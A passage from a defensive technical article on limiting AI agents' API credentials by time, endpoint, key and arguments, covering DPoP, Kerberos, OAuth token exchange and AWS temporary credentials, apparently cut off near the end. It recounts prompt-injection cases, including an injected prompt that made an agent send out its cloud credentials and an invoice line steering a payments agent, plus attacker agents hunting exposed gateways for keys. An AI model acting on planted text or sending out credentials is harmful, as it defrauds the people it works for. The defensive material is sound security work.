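# Endpoint-bound, short-lived API credentials for AI agents

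## What can a stolen or misused agent credential do?

An endpoint-bound, short-lived credential is a secret that lets a program perform a few named operations on an outside service for a few minutes. Security engineers propose such credentials for AI agents, software in which a language model decides the next step and ordinary code carries it out. An agent that pays invoices or files bug reports has to prove to other companies' servers that it is allowed to do so. Many agents use a password-like string that gives far more access than the job needs and works until someone cancels it.

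### Keys, tokens and endpoints

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations a service offers to other programs. Each operation is an endpoint, which programmers write as a method and a path. For example, `GET /invoices/17` fetches invoice 17, and `POST /payments` creates a payment. In documentation, programmers put braces around the part of the path that changes from call to call, as in `GET /invoices/{id}`. The calling program sends its request with a credential attached, and the server checks whether the credential covers the operation before answering or refusing.

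The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a customer generates once on a settings page and pastes into a program. It usually has no expiry date, and on many services it grants all of the account's permissions. A more careful design adds an authorization server, which checks who is asking and issues a token for the program to present to the API. The token carries a scope, which is a list of named permissions such as "read invoices", and normally an expiry time. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one app access a user's account on another, works this way. A scope is often coarser than an endpoint, because one permission may allow a dozen operations.

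API keys and most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The server receives the same string from the owner and from a thief, so it can't tell them apart. If a service can derive narrower tokens from a long-lived or broad secret, that secret is the master credential, and its theft is the worst case.

Agents keep these strings in a few predictable places, including environment variables and configuration files. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts; developers often store a batch of them in a file called `.env`. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers and logged which files a thief requested. These included `.env`, `.aws/credentials`, and two files that belong to popular coding agents, `.claude.json`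 and `.cursor/mcp.json`. Over six days, the thief took 53 planted credentials and tried to use them to call Amazon's cheapest generative model within ten seconds of each theft.

Credentials also end up in the model's context, the text that the model works from, when a user pastes one into the instructions or the agent opens a file that contains one. This is a poor place for a secret because the agent's software repeatedly sends the context to the model's server and may also write it to logs.

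### Theft and misuse

An agent's credential can cause harm through theft or misuse. In theft, an outsider copies the credential and uses it. In misuse, the agent that properly holds the credential makes a harmful call with it, either because some text misled the model or because the model made a mistake. Misuse doesn't require an attacker. For example, an agent might pay the same bill twice after a network timeout. Theft and misuse need different remedies. A token that expires quickly or works only from one machine hinders a thief, but these limits don't stop an agent from misusing its access, because it is the right caller on the right machine with a valid token.

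The most common way to deliberately cause misuse is prompt injection, which means planting text that the model will treat as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and no known method makes it reliably keep them apart. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker controls part of what the user submits, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts instructions on a web page or in a document for an agent to fetch. An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the agent. The survey lists real incidents in which prompt injection gave access to private code repositories and attackers reached users' bank accounts through web-browsing agents.

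The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to open the file and overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to touch that file, but caused the damage without breaking into anything. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

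An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy in this sense. The attacker has no key to the payments API but can get the agent to use its own. Attackers also have more places to put misleading input than in Hardy's 1988 example, where the user had only one field for a file name. An agent may act on any sentence it reads.

An attacker who misuses an agent can also steal its credentials. *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (ClawBeat, 2026) summarizes an attack that the security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated in October 2026 on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. A single injected prompt got an agent to fetch credentials from the internal address where Amazon's cloud provides them to each machine, and to send them out. The researchers could then use the credentials without the agent, and the default permissions allowed them to read, change and delete every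 other agent in the same account and region. The credentials were temporary, but a short lifetime does not provide enough protection on its own when permissions are this broad.

### Why agents are worse than fixed programs

A payroll script calls the same few endpoints every night, so an administrator can read its code and grant access to only those endpoints. Kim and colleagues note that an agent can instead choose its workflow while it runs, based on the task and what it has just read. Hartman (2026) notes in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* that a fixed set of permissions suits agents poorly, because an agent may need to post to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. The easy solution is to grant every permission the agent might need, but then even a two-minute job can run with a credential that gives access to the whole account.

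In an Internet-Draft, an individual working document submitted to the body that writes internet standards, Hartman argues for a credential broker, a service that holds keys so that agents don't have to. The draft's account of the problem is useful even to readers who doubt this solution. Agents gather keys to many services in one process, so anyone who compromises that process gets all of them. Agents also act for users who are not present at each step, so no one is there to notice a strange call. Hartman goes too far in saying that attacks such as prompt injection have no counterpart in older service architectures, since Hardy's compiler is a fair counterpart and web programmers have dealt with hostile input for decades. The difference is one of degree, though a large one. Kim and colleagues describe a general tradeoff in which each gain in flexibility, whether in what an agent reads, which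 tools it may pick or how it orders its work, gives an attacker another way in.

### LiteLLM, twice in one year

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and the firms that sell access to language models. Its users send every request to one address, and the gateway forwards each request with the right provider's key, so it has to hold all of those keys.

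On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched each machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled the project's own. The project believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its build system that had also been compromised, which would mean that they used stolen credentials to steal more.

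The size of the damage is harder to establish. LiteLLM says the malicious packages were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but its warning covers everyone who installed the package before 16:00. A separate security alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. Users of the project's official Docker image were not affected, because it installs pinned versions of its components. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the malicious releases may have exposed secrets from more than 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Hartman's estimate of over 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities deserves more caution, because it appears in passing in a document that argues for a remedy.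 All these figures measure exposure, not how many of the secrets anyone later used.

The second compromise, in October, began with a mistake in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master credential to an internal tool that it used to run AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the credential. About five months later, an attacker used it to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of the project's GitHub repositories (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In its own analysis, the company reported three stolen GitHub tokens in all (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). On October 21 the attacker released another version that harvested credentials. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz estimated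 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of Martin's report on October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through that release.

The key still worked after the file containing it was deleted in May, and an attacker used it in October. If the key had expired after a day, the attacker would have needed another way in.

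### Agents that hunt for keys

Attackers now use their own agents for this work. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that the company's decoy network, MadPot, had captured requests from attackers' agents between October 3 and November 5. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a network's defenses by attacking it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals have used it since at least August. The developer withdrew the code on October 8, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers could find more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet.

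Some of Amazon's decoys imitated language-model servers. The attackers' agents mistook them for their own servers and sent Amazon their working context, including their instructions, tool histories and findings. Whoever runs an agent's model server likewise receives any secret in that agent's context. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), a detailed summary of Amazon's post, lists LiteLLM and Dify, a tool for building AI applications, among the targets. The agents looked for installations exposed to the internet, extracted the model providers' keys, tested them and pooled the working ones to run more searches. Baba Aissa's *Pirater pour survivre* (2026) also describes attackers using stolen model keys to run their own agents.

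The attackers graded their finds. A lead was level 1, a key that made a successful call was level 2, and level 3 required something they could exploit, such as readable data or a balance to spend. They marked down any key that had been public for more than 30 days, although LiteLLM's five-month-old key shows that an old key can still be very valuable to a thief.

This took little ingenuity. Digital Matters reports that the agents tried unfinished installations, management pages without a login and default administrator passwords, including LiteLLM's. For *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten, or almost 300, accepted a default master key or required no credential. Each could hold keys for several providers. Shriki also found a flaw that let anyone open a session on one part of the gateway with any made-up bearer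 token, and confirmed it on hundreds of live installations.

Automation also makes attacks faster. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes another Amazon decoy, which offered fake tools to visiting agents. One agent read the tools' descriptions and, 348 milliseconds later, picked the tool that returned cloud credentials. It had tested those credentials within ten seconds, and it carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. A security team that took an hour to revoke the key, which is fast for humans, would act long after such an agent had finished.

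### A payments agent

A small invented case makes the stakes easier to follow. A company runs an agent that pays its suppliers through an accounting service. The agent holds a master credential, an API key that opens all 60 of the service's endpoints and has no expiry date. An employee asks the agent to pay one invoice. The task takes two minutes and needs three endpoints:

- `GET /invoices/{id}`, to read the amount due and the vendor's number
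- `GET /vendors/{id}`, to look up the vendor's bank details
- `POST /payments`, to send the money

The agent doesn't need the other 57 endpoints for its task. Suppose some of them change a vendor's bank details, export the payroll and add new users. A thief who copies the key from the agent's `.env` file can call all 60 endpoints from anywhere until someone revokes the key. By adding a new user, the thief might even keep access after the key is revoked.

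An attacker can also misuse the credential without stealing it, by planting a line of text in the invoice. If the text leads the agent to change the vendor's bank details, the attack uses one of the 57 endpoints the task doesn't need, so a credential limited to the other three would stop it. If the text leads the agent to pay a different vendor, or ten times the amount, that limit would not stop the attack, because it uses `POST /payments`, which the agent needs to do its job.

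## What can a token be bound to?

Binding a token means attaching a condition that a server checks before accepting the token. A payments agent, for example, could hold a token that works only for `POST /payments`, only for the next two minutes, and only from software that has a certain private key. The issuer usually writes these conditions into the token and signs it so the holder can't change them. Some issuers instead hand out a random string, and the API server queries the issuer to find out what the string permits. In both designs, a condition has no effect unless the API server checks it.

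### Seven kinds of binding

| Binding | What the checker compares | Who checks | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The expiry time with the current time | The API server | Any use after expiry |
| Number of uses | The token's identifier with a record of used tokens | The API server | Repeated calls |
| Audience | The server named in the token with the server's own name | The API server | Use at a different service |
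| HTTP method and path | The permitted operation with the one in the request | The API server, or a gateway in front of it | Calls to other endpoints |
| Arguments | The permitted values, such as a payee and an amount, with those in the request | The API server | The right operation with the wrong values |
| Private key | The key named in the token with the key the caller proves it has | The API server | Use by someone who copied only the token |
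| Machine or workload | Evidence about the caller's hardware or software with the expected values | Usually the issuer, before it grants a token | Requests for tokens from an unapproved machine or program |

A workload is a running program, such as one container in a cloud. Binding a token to a private key or a machine limits who can use it. Binding it to a method, a path or arguments limits what any holder, including the agent, can do with it.

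Only a limit on the number of uses stops an agent from paying the same bill twice, because the second request meets every other condition. This limit is awkward to enforce because the server has to keep a record of the tokens it has received, and a service that runs on many machines has to share that record among them.

### Three meanings of "endpoint-bound"

People use "endpoint" for at least three things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) uses "tool endpoint" for a whole API, database or file system. Corporate security teams often use "endpoint" for a laptop or phone, as *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) does when describing keys that work only while a verified user is present on an endpoint. In API documentation, the word usually means a single operation, such as `POST /payments`.

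The accounting service that the payments agent uses has 60 operations. A token bound to the accounting server works for all 60. A token bound to the agent's machine also works for all 60, but only from that machine. A token bound to `POST /payments` works only for that operation. "Endpoint-bound" in a product description could mean any of these, so a buyer should ask which one the vendor means.

### DPoP, step by step

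Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an extension to OAuth that ties a token to a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define it as RFC 9449, one of the numbered documents that contain internet standards. The result is a sender-constrained token, which works only together with proof that the caller holds a particular private key. The process has five steps:

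1. The agent's software generates a key pair. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and can show anyone the public key, which checks them.
2. The software asks the authorization server for a token. It attaches a small signed message, called a DPoP proof, that contains the public key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and computes a fingerprint of the public key, which is a short string that in practice no other key will produce. It puts the fingerprint in the token, in a field called `jkt`.
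4. For every API call, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The API server checks the proof against the request and checks that the fingerprint of the proof's public key matches the one in the token.

For a payment, the main part of the proof might look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "e81c-49d0-a7f2",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.accounts.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796472015,
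  "ath": "Zk4v...8sQ"
}
```

The `htm` and `htu` fields give the HTTP method and the URL. The `iat` field gives the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970, and `jti` is an identifier that the software never uses again. The `ath` field is a hash of the token, which prevents anyone from pairing the proof with a different token. A thief who copies only the token can't sign a valid proof for it, because the fingerprint of any other key won't match.

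A thief who captures a token and a proof together can reuse them with the same method and URL until the proof expires, which Fett and colleagues say should preferably take seconds or minutes. A server can prevent such replays by recording each `jti` value and refusing repeats, but this requires the same shared record as any limit on uses. The proof does not cover the query string (the part of a URL after the question mark), the body or most headers. A thief who intercepts a payment request before it reaches the server could therefore change the payee and still present a valid proof. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this.

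Someone who controls the client (the calling software) can also sign proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them elsewhere, outside the bank's audit controls. An agent under prompt injection could do the same if it can run code that uses the key. The server can guard against this by requiring each proof to contain a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied. Even without nonces, the prepared proofs stop working when the token expires, because each one contains that token's hash.

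DPoP also gives no protection, and raises no error, at servers that don't support it. Fett and colleagues expect such a server to accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, because software that reads these tokens normally ignores fields it doesn't recognize.

### The proof names a URL, but the token doesn't

DPoP binds a token to a key but does not restrict it to one endpoint. The token contains only the key's fingerprint and whatever scope the issuer granted. The method and URL are in the proof, which the caller writes, so the rightful holder can sign a new proof for any endpoint within that scope.

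Suppose the payments agent has a DPoP token whose scope covers all 60 endpoints, and a line in an invoice causes it to try to change a vendor's bank details. The agent's software signs a proof for `PUT /vendors/204`. The signature, key, method, URL and time are all correct, so the server makes the change. The server has checked that the proof matches the request, but no one has decided that this task should include changing bank details.

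Keeping the private key in a hardware chip doesn't change this result. Fett and colleagues note that attackers who run code inside the client can't copy the key but can keep using it to sign proofs while the client is online. To restrict an agent to one endpoint, the issuer has to put that limit in the token.

### Certificates and signed requests

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) ties a token to the caller's connection instead of using a separate proof. The connection uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind `https` addresses. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate. The API server hashes the certificate from the current connection and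 refuses the request if the two hashes differ.

This check doesn't use any part of the request, so it works the same way for `GET /invoices/17` and `POST /payments`. It also leaves no separate proof for an attacker to capture and replay. The main drawbacks are operational. The server has to decide whether to request a certificate before it receives the token. Many companies also end the TLS connection at a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic across servers, which needs a secure way to pass on the certificate details. Tokens also stop working when the client replaces its certificate.

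Amazon Web Services' Signature Version 4 covers much more of the request, and the caller never sends its secret key. According to AWS's documentation, the caller writes out the method, path, query string, selected headers and a hash of the body in a fixed order. It hashes that text, adds the date and some other details, and signs the result with HMAC, which combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code. AWS repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the codes differ.

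The caller doesn't sign directly with its secret. It first derives a narrower key in four steps:

```text
DateKey    = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20261205")
RegionKey  = HMAC(DateKey, "us-east-1")
ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, "s3")
SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")
```

Inverting HMAC to recover the secret is impractical, so a thief who obtained only this signing key could sign requests for just one service, in one region, with one date.

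The three methods cover different parts of a request:

| Part of the request | DPoP proof | Certificate-bound token | Signature Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and path | Yes | No | Yes |
| Query string | No | No | Yes |
| Headers | Only the token, through its hash | No | The host, Amazon's own headers and any others the caller selects |
| Body | No | No | Yes, with an exception for S3 |
| Time | Yes | No | Yes |

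Callers of S3, Amazon's file storage service, can put the fixed text `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` where the body's hash would go, so the signature doesn't cover the file's contents. TLS protects the whole request in transit under all three methods, so these differences matter most where the encryption ends, such as at a gateway.

Signing more of a request makes the request harder for an outsider to alter, but it doesn't restrict the caller who signs. The holder of an AWS secret can produce a valid signature for any request, and AWS relies on separate permission rules to refuse requests the account shouldn't make.

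### A token for `POST /payments`

The issuer can write limits on the caller into the token in two standard ways. One is the audience, the only server that should accept the token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) specifies how a client requests an audience. The client adds a parameter such as `resource=https://api.accounts.example/` to its token request, and the issuer puts that address, or a name for it, in the token's `aud` field. A malicious service that receives the token can't use it at a different service. A bearer token with two audiences loses this protection, because each service can use it at the other.

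An audience normally covers a whole API. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig give the example of SCIM, a standard API for managing user accounts, which has separate addresses for users, groups and schemas. They tell the client to request the base address so that the token works at all of these addresses. An issuer could instead use the full address of `/payments` as the audience, but a URL doesn't include an HTTP method, so the audience still wouldn't distinguish creating a payment from listing past payments.

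Structured permissions fill this gap. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details` (RFC 9396), which describes the permitted access in as much detail as the API's designers want. One of their examples is a transfer of 123.50 euros to a named merchant's bank account. The contents of a token for the payments agent could look like this:

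```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.accounts.example",
  "aud": "https://api.accounts.example/",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472120,
  "jti": "pay-7f3a91",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "mR7x...q2E" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["https://api.accounts.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["POST"],
    "vendor": "V-204",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "1250.00"
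  }]
}
```

This token expires 120 seconds after the issuer creates it. Its `jti` field lets the API server accept it only once, and `cnf` contains the fingerprint of the agent's DPoP key. The final block limits the token to one operation, one vendor and one amount. If a planted instruction changes the vendor or the amount, the request no longer matches the token and the API server can refuse it. This works only if the vendor and amount came from a source the attacker couldn't influence.

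The standard provides the outer structure and a few common fields, such as `locations` and `actions`. The API's designers choose the permitted values, define fields like `vendor` and `amount`, and must write the code that compares those fields with the request. The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

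The common fields are easy to misuse because the client receives every combination of the values in a block. If a developer puts both `GET` and `POST` in one block with the payments agent's three paths, the agent gets six operations instead of the three it needs. One of the extra operations is `POST /vendors/{id}`, which on some services might change a vendor's details. Writing a separate block for each method, or for each endpoint, avoids this problem.

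Lodderstedt and colleagues also acknowledge that software has no standard way to compare two sets of permissions. Permission to write may include permission to read on one API but not on another. A general-purpose authorization server therefore can't determine whether a new request is narrower than an earlier one unless someone programs it with that API's rules. The standard also doesn't give agents a way to look up what each permission type requires on an unfamiliar API. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a machine-readable description of each type.

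### Many operations at one URL

Binding a token to a method and path works only if different operations have different methods or paths, and some popular designs send everything to one URL. For example, clients of GraphQL, a query language for APIs, usually send every request to an address like `POST /graphql` and describe what they want in the body, so a request that creates a payment has the same method and path as one that deletes a vendor. A GraphQL request can include an operation name, but the client chooses that name, so the server has to parse the query and read the names of the fields it calls to find out what the request will do.

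The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has the same problem. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires each server to offer a single URL, such as `https://example.com/mcp`, and clients send every message there with `POST`, naming the tool in the body. A token bound to `POST /mcp` therefore works for every tool on that server. This also weakens DPoP, because its proofs contain the same method and URL for every call. A thief who captures a token and an unused proof for a weather lookup could use them to call a payment tool on the same server.

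The protocol's July 2026 revision made the operation easier to check. Previously, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains, a gateway had to parse the body to find out which operation a request called. Clients must now repeat that information in headers:

```text
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_payment
Mcp-Param-Vendor: V-204
```

A gateway can compare `Mcp-Name` with the tools that a token permits. It can also check arguments if the tool's designer marks certain parameters, because clients then have to copy their values into headers. Marking parameters is optional for each server. The protocol doesn't allow it for parameters of the decimal number type, so a payment tool would need to accept the amount as text or as a whole number of cents for the gateway to check it.

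A gateway can safely rely on a header only if it matches the body. Otherwise, an attacker could write `get_invoice` in the header and call `create_payment` in the body. The specification therefore requires a server that processes the body to reject a request if the two don't match. A gateway also has to decode names before checking them, because clients can send unusual names in encoded form. A list of forbidden tools might miss an encoded name, so a list of permitted tools is safer.

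Even an accurate tool name may reveal little about what a call does. One of the specification's examples is a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database query the caller sends. A token limited to that tool could still read or change a lot of data. To restrict access further, the server would need to inspect the query or replace the tool with several narrower ones.

DPoP doesn't sign these headers, but its specification (Fett et al.) allows developers to add other information to a proof. An MCP client could include the tool's name and a hash of the request body. If the server checked these fields, a thief couldn't reuse a proof made for one tool to call another.

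### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, combines most of these bindings. The design is based on passkeys, which people use to sign in to websites without a password. A phone or laptop creates a different key pair for each site, often in secure hardware. The browser allows each key to be used only on its own site, so a fake site can't trick the user into using the real site's key. Unmodified passkeys don't suit agents because each use requires a human gesture.

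In Ganesan's design, the agent never holds a key. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps a key in secure hardware for each service that the agent calls. When a user connects the agent to a service, the authenticator drafts a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, any actions that need fresh human approval, and an expiry time. The actions use the structured format of RFC 9396. The user reads a plain-language version and signs it with an ordinary passkey.

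When the agent wants to sign in to a service, its runtime, the ordinary software that launched it, takes the service's address from the live connection. The model can't supply a different address. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate and signs a statement containing the address, the action, a one-time challenge from the service, and a counter that rises with each use. If the counter doesn't rise, the service revokes the credential because someone may have cloned the key. If an action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the user's phone, and the resulting signature covers only that action.

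The service then issues a short-lived DPoP token. It still has to limit that token to the approved action, because DPoP alone would let the agent use the token anywhere within its scope.

The proposal also shows how a service can check the caller's machine. Secure hardware can sign evidence about itself and the software it runs, a process called attestation. The format differs between manufacturers, so Ganesan converts the evidence into four levels:

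- Level 0: software holds the keys.
- Level 1: the operating system's key store or a cloud platform protects them, without dedicated hardware.
- Level 2: a dedicated chip holds them, but the rest of the machine is not isolated.
- Level 3: protected hardware isolates both the keys and the agent's code.

A service could then require level 2 and human approval before an agent publishes a software package, for example.

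No one has yet built the full system, and Ganesan reports no measurements. In Ganesan's own judgment, the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. The design is weaker on laptops because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature from the chip. The authenticator instead checks in software that it launched the program, and an attacker with administrator access can defeat that check. Users may also start approving requests without reading them.

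An attacker who can plant text for the agent to read can still misuse any service that the mandate permits. If the mandate allows payments to any vendor without fresh approval, the authenticator will sign a payment to the wrong vendor.

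## How does a ticket-granting service turn one master credential into narrow tickets?

A ticket-granting service is a server that checks each access request against a policy and then issues a ticket, a short-lived token limited to named endpoints. The service derives the ticket from a master credential, which the agent does not need to hold. The name comes from Kerberos, a login system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built in the 1980s for its campus network. Windows networks still use Kerberos by default, and newer web systems follow similar steps.

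### Kerberos, message by message

Kerberos lets people use many services on a network without sending a password to any of them, even if an attacker can read and change the traffic. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) specifies the current version (RFC 4120). A central server called the key distribution center shares a different secret key with each user and each service. A user's key normally comes from their password. The center has two parts, an authentication server that handles logins and a ticket-granting server that handles later requests.

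Suppose Ana logs in and opens a file on a file server. Her computer exchanges six messages with the servers:

1. **Login request.** The computer sends Ana's name to the authentication server. It usually adds the current time, encrypted with Ana's key, to show that she typed the right password.
2. **Login reply.** The authentication server creates a random session key and sends it back in two forms. One copy is inside a ticket-granting ticket, along with Ana's name and an expiry time. Only the ticket-granting server has the key to this ticket, so Ana's computer can't read or alter it. The other copy is encrypted with Ana's key, so her computer can read it.
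3. **Ticket request.** The computer sends the ticket-granting server the ticket, the name of the file server, and an authenticator, which is Ana's name and the current time encrypted with the session key. The ticket-granting server opens the ticket with its own key, finds the session key inside, and uses that to open the authenticator.
4. **Ticket reply.** The ticket-granting server creates a second session key. It puts one copy in a service ticket that only the file server can open, and encrypts the other with the first session key for Ana's computer.
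5. **Use.** The computer sends the file server the service ticket and a fresh authenticator, encrypted with the second session key. The file server opens the ticket and then the authenticator, and checks that the names match.
6. **Confirmation (optional).** The file server returns the time from the authenticator, encrypted with the second session key. A fake server couldn't do this because it couldn't open the ticket.

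An eavesdropper who copies a service ticket can't use it without the session key. The authenticator therefore does the same job as a DPoP proof. The file server accepts an authenticator only if its timestamp is close to the server's own time, typically within five minutes. Unless the server has another defense against replays, it must store every authenticator from that window and refuse repeats. If it loses this record, it must refuse all requests until that window has passed.

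Neuman and colleagues recommend a maximum ticket lifetime of one day and a minimum of five minutes. A service ticket can't outlast the ticket-granting ticket used to obtain it. For longer jobs, a client can ask for a renewable ticket, which it must exchange for a new one before each expiry, for up to a week in total. At each renewal, the center can check a list of tickets that users have reported stolen. Logging in again for each new ticket would require the client to have constant access to its long-term key, which Neuman and colleagues consider riskier.

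Clock tolerance also extends a ticket's life, because the file server allows for clock error when it checks the expiry time. With a five-minute tolerance, it may accept a ticket for almost five minutes after it expires. This hardly matters for a ticket that lasts a day, but a 60-second ticket could last up to six times as long.

### A Kerberos ticket names a service

The service ticket identifies Ana to the file server, which decides which files she may open. Any user can request a ticket for any service, so Neuman and colleagues warn against treating a ticket as permission. If the accounting service used plain Kerberos tickets, the payments agent's ticket would name the whole service, and the agent could call every endpoint its account was allowed to use.

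A Kerberos client can ask the ticket-granting server to seal finer restrictions into a ticket, and the server copies them into any ticket it later derives from that one. A service that doesn't recognize a restriction must refuse the ticket. However, many programs written for the 1993 version of the specification ignored restrictions they didn't recognize, so clients couldn't rely on restrictions being enforced. The ticket format could have supported tickets for single operations, but each service would have had to define and enforce the limits itself.

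### OAuth token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines a similar step for web APIs. A client sends an existing token to an authorization server and gets a different one back. In the specification's example, a public web server exchanges the token that came with a customer's request for one that works at an internal server and lasts 60 seconds.

The main fields in the request are:

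| Field | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | Fixed text that identifies the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Yes | A token for the person or program on whose behalf the client is asking |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | The type of that token |
| `actor_token` | No | A token for the party that will act, such as an agent |
| `resource` or `audience` | No | The address or name of the server where the new token should work |
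| `scope` | No | The permissions the client wants |

The new token may or may not name the agent. Under impersonation, it names only Ana, and the API can't tell the agent's calls from hers. Under delegation, it names Ana in the `sub` field and the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the new `act` field names the second agent and contains the first one's `act` field. An API must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are listed only for information. Ana's original token can also have a `may_act` field, which names a party that is allowed to act for her.

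RFC 8693 suggests limiting the new token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. One of its examples exchanges a token with the scope `orders profile history` for a token with the same scope at a different server. The new token expires 3,010 seconds (about 50 minutes) after the old one. The old token normally keeps working after the exchange, and canceling it doesn't necessarily cancel the new one.

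A client can widen its access by accident, because the server treats a request as asking for every scope at every target. A request that lists two scopes and three servers therefore asks for six combinations. Operators have to add their own rule against widening. For example, AuthHero, a small authentication project, rejects any scope that the original token doesn't have.

The record of who acted for whom can also be false. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness reported to the OAuth working group in February. A compromised program in the middle of a chain can submit a `subject_token` from one job with an `actor_token` from another, and the authorization server may then sign a token that records a delegation that never happened. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan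 and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for validating a chain of actors and proposes six ways to record one. Both documents are individual drafts.

### Temporary credentials on AWS

AWS gives out temporary credentials through its Security Token Service. An administrator creates a role, which is a set of permissions, and lists who may assume it. A program on that list calls `AssumeRole` and receives a temporary key for signing requests, along with a session token. According to AWS's *AssumeRole* reference, the caller can include a session policy that narrows the result:

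```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/2026/*"
  }]
}
```

The credentials can do only what both the role and the session policy allow:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

Suppose the role can read and write files in the `invoices` and `payroll` folders but can't delete anything. With the policy above, the credentials can only read invoices from 2026. Even if the policy allowed deletion, the credentials couldn't delete files because the role can't.

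Session policies can limit the credentials to one action on one file, but they can't exceed 2,048 characters. AWS compares five operations that return temporary credentials and lists a 15-minute minimum lifetime for each, so an agent that needs two minutes of access gets credentials that last at least 15. For `AssumeRole`, the default is one hour and the maximum is 12 hours.

The session policy is also optional, and the caller writes it. Without one, the session gets all of the role's permissions. If the agent itself can call `AssumeRole`, an attacker who controls the agent can call it again without a session policy. To enforce the limit, a separate service has to make the call and give the agent only the resulting credentials.

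AWS also issues identity tokens with much shorter lifetimes, from 60 seconds to one hour, with a default of five minutes. These tokens prove to an outside service which AWS account and role a program is using, and that service decides what the program may do. They don't give access to AWS itself. An administrator can restrict which tokens a program may request. An example in AWS's *Getting started with outbound identity federation* allows only one audience and a lifetime of at most 300 seconds. According to its *GetWebIdentityToken* reference, AWS also refuses to issue an identity token that would extend the caller's session beyond its original expiry, a rule that RFC 8693 lacks.

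### Installation tokens on GitHub

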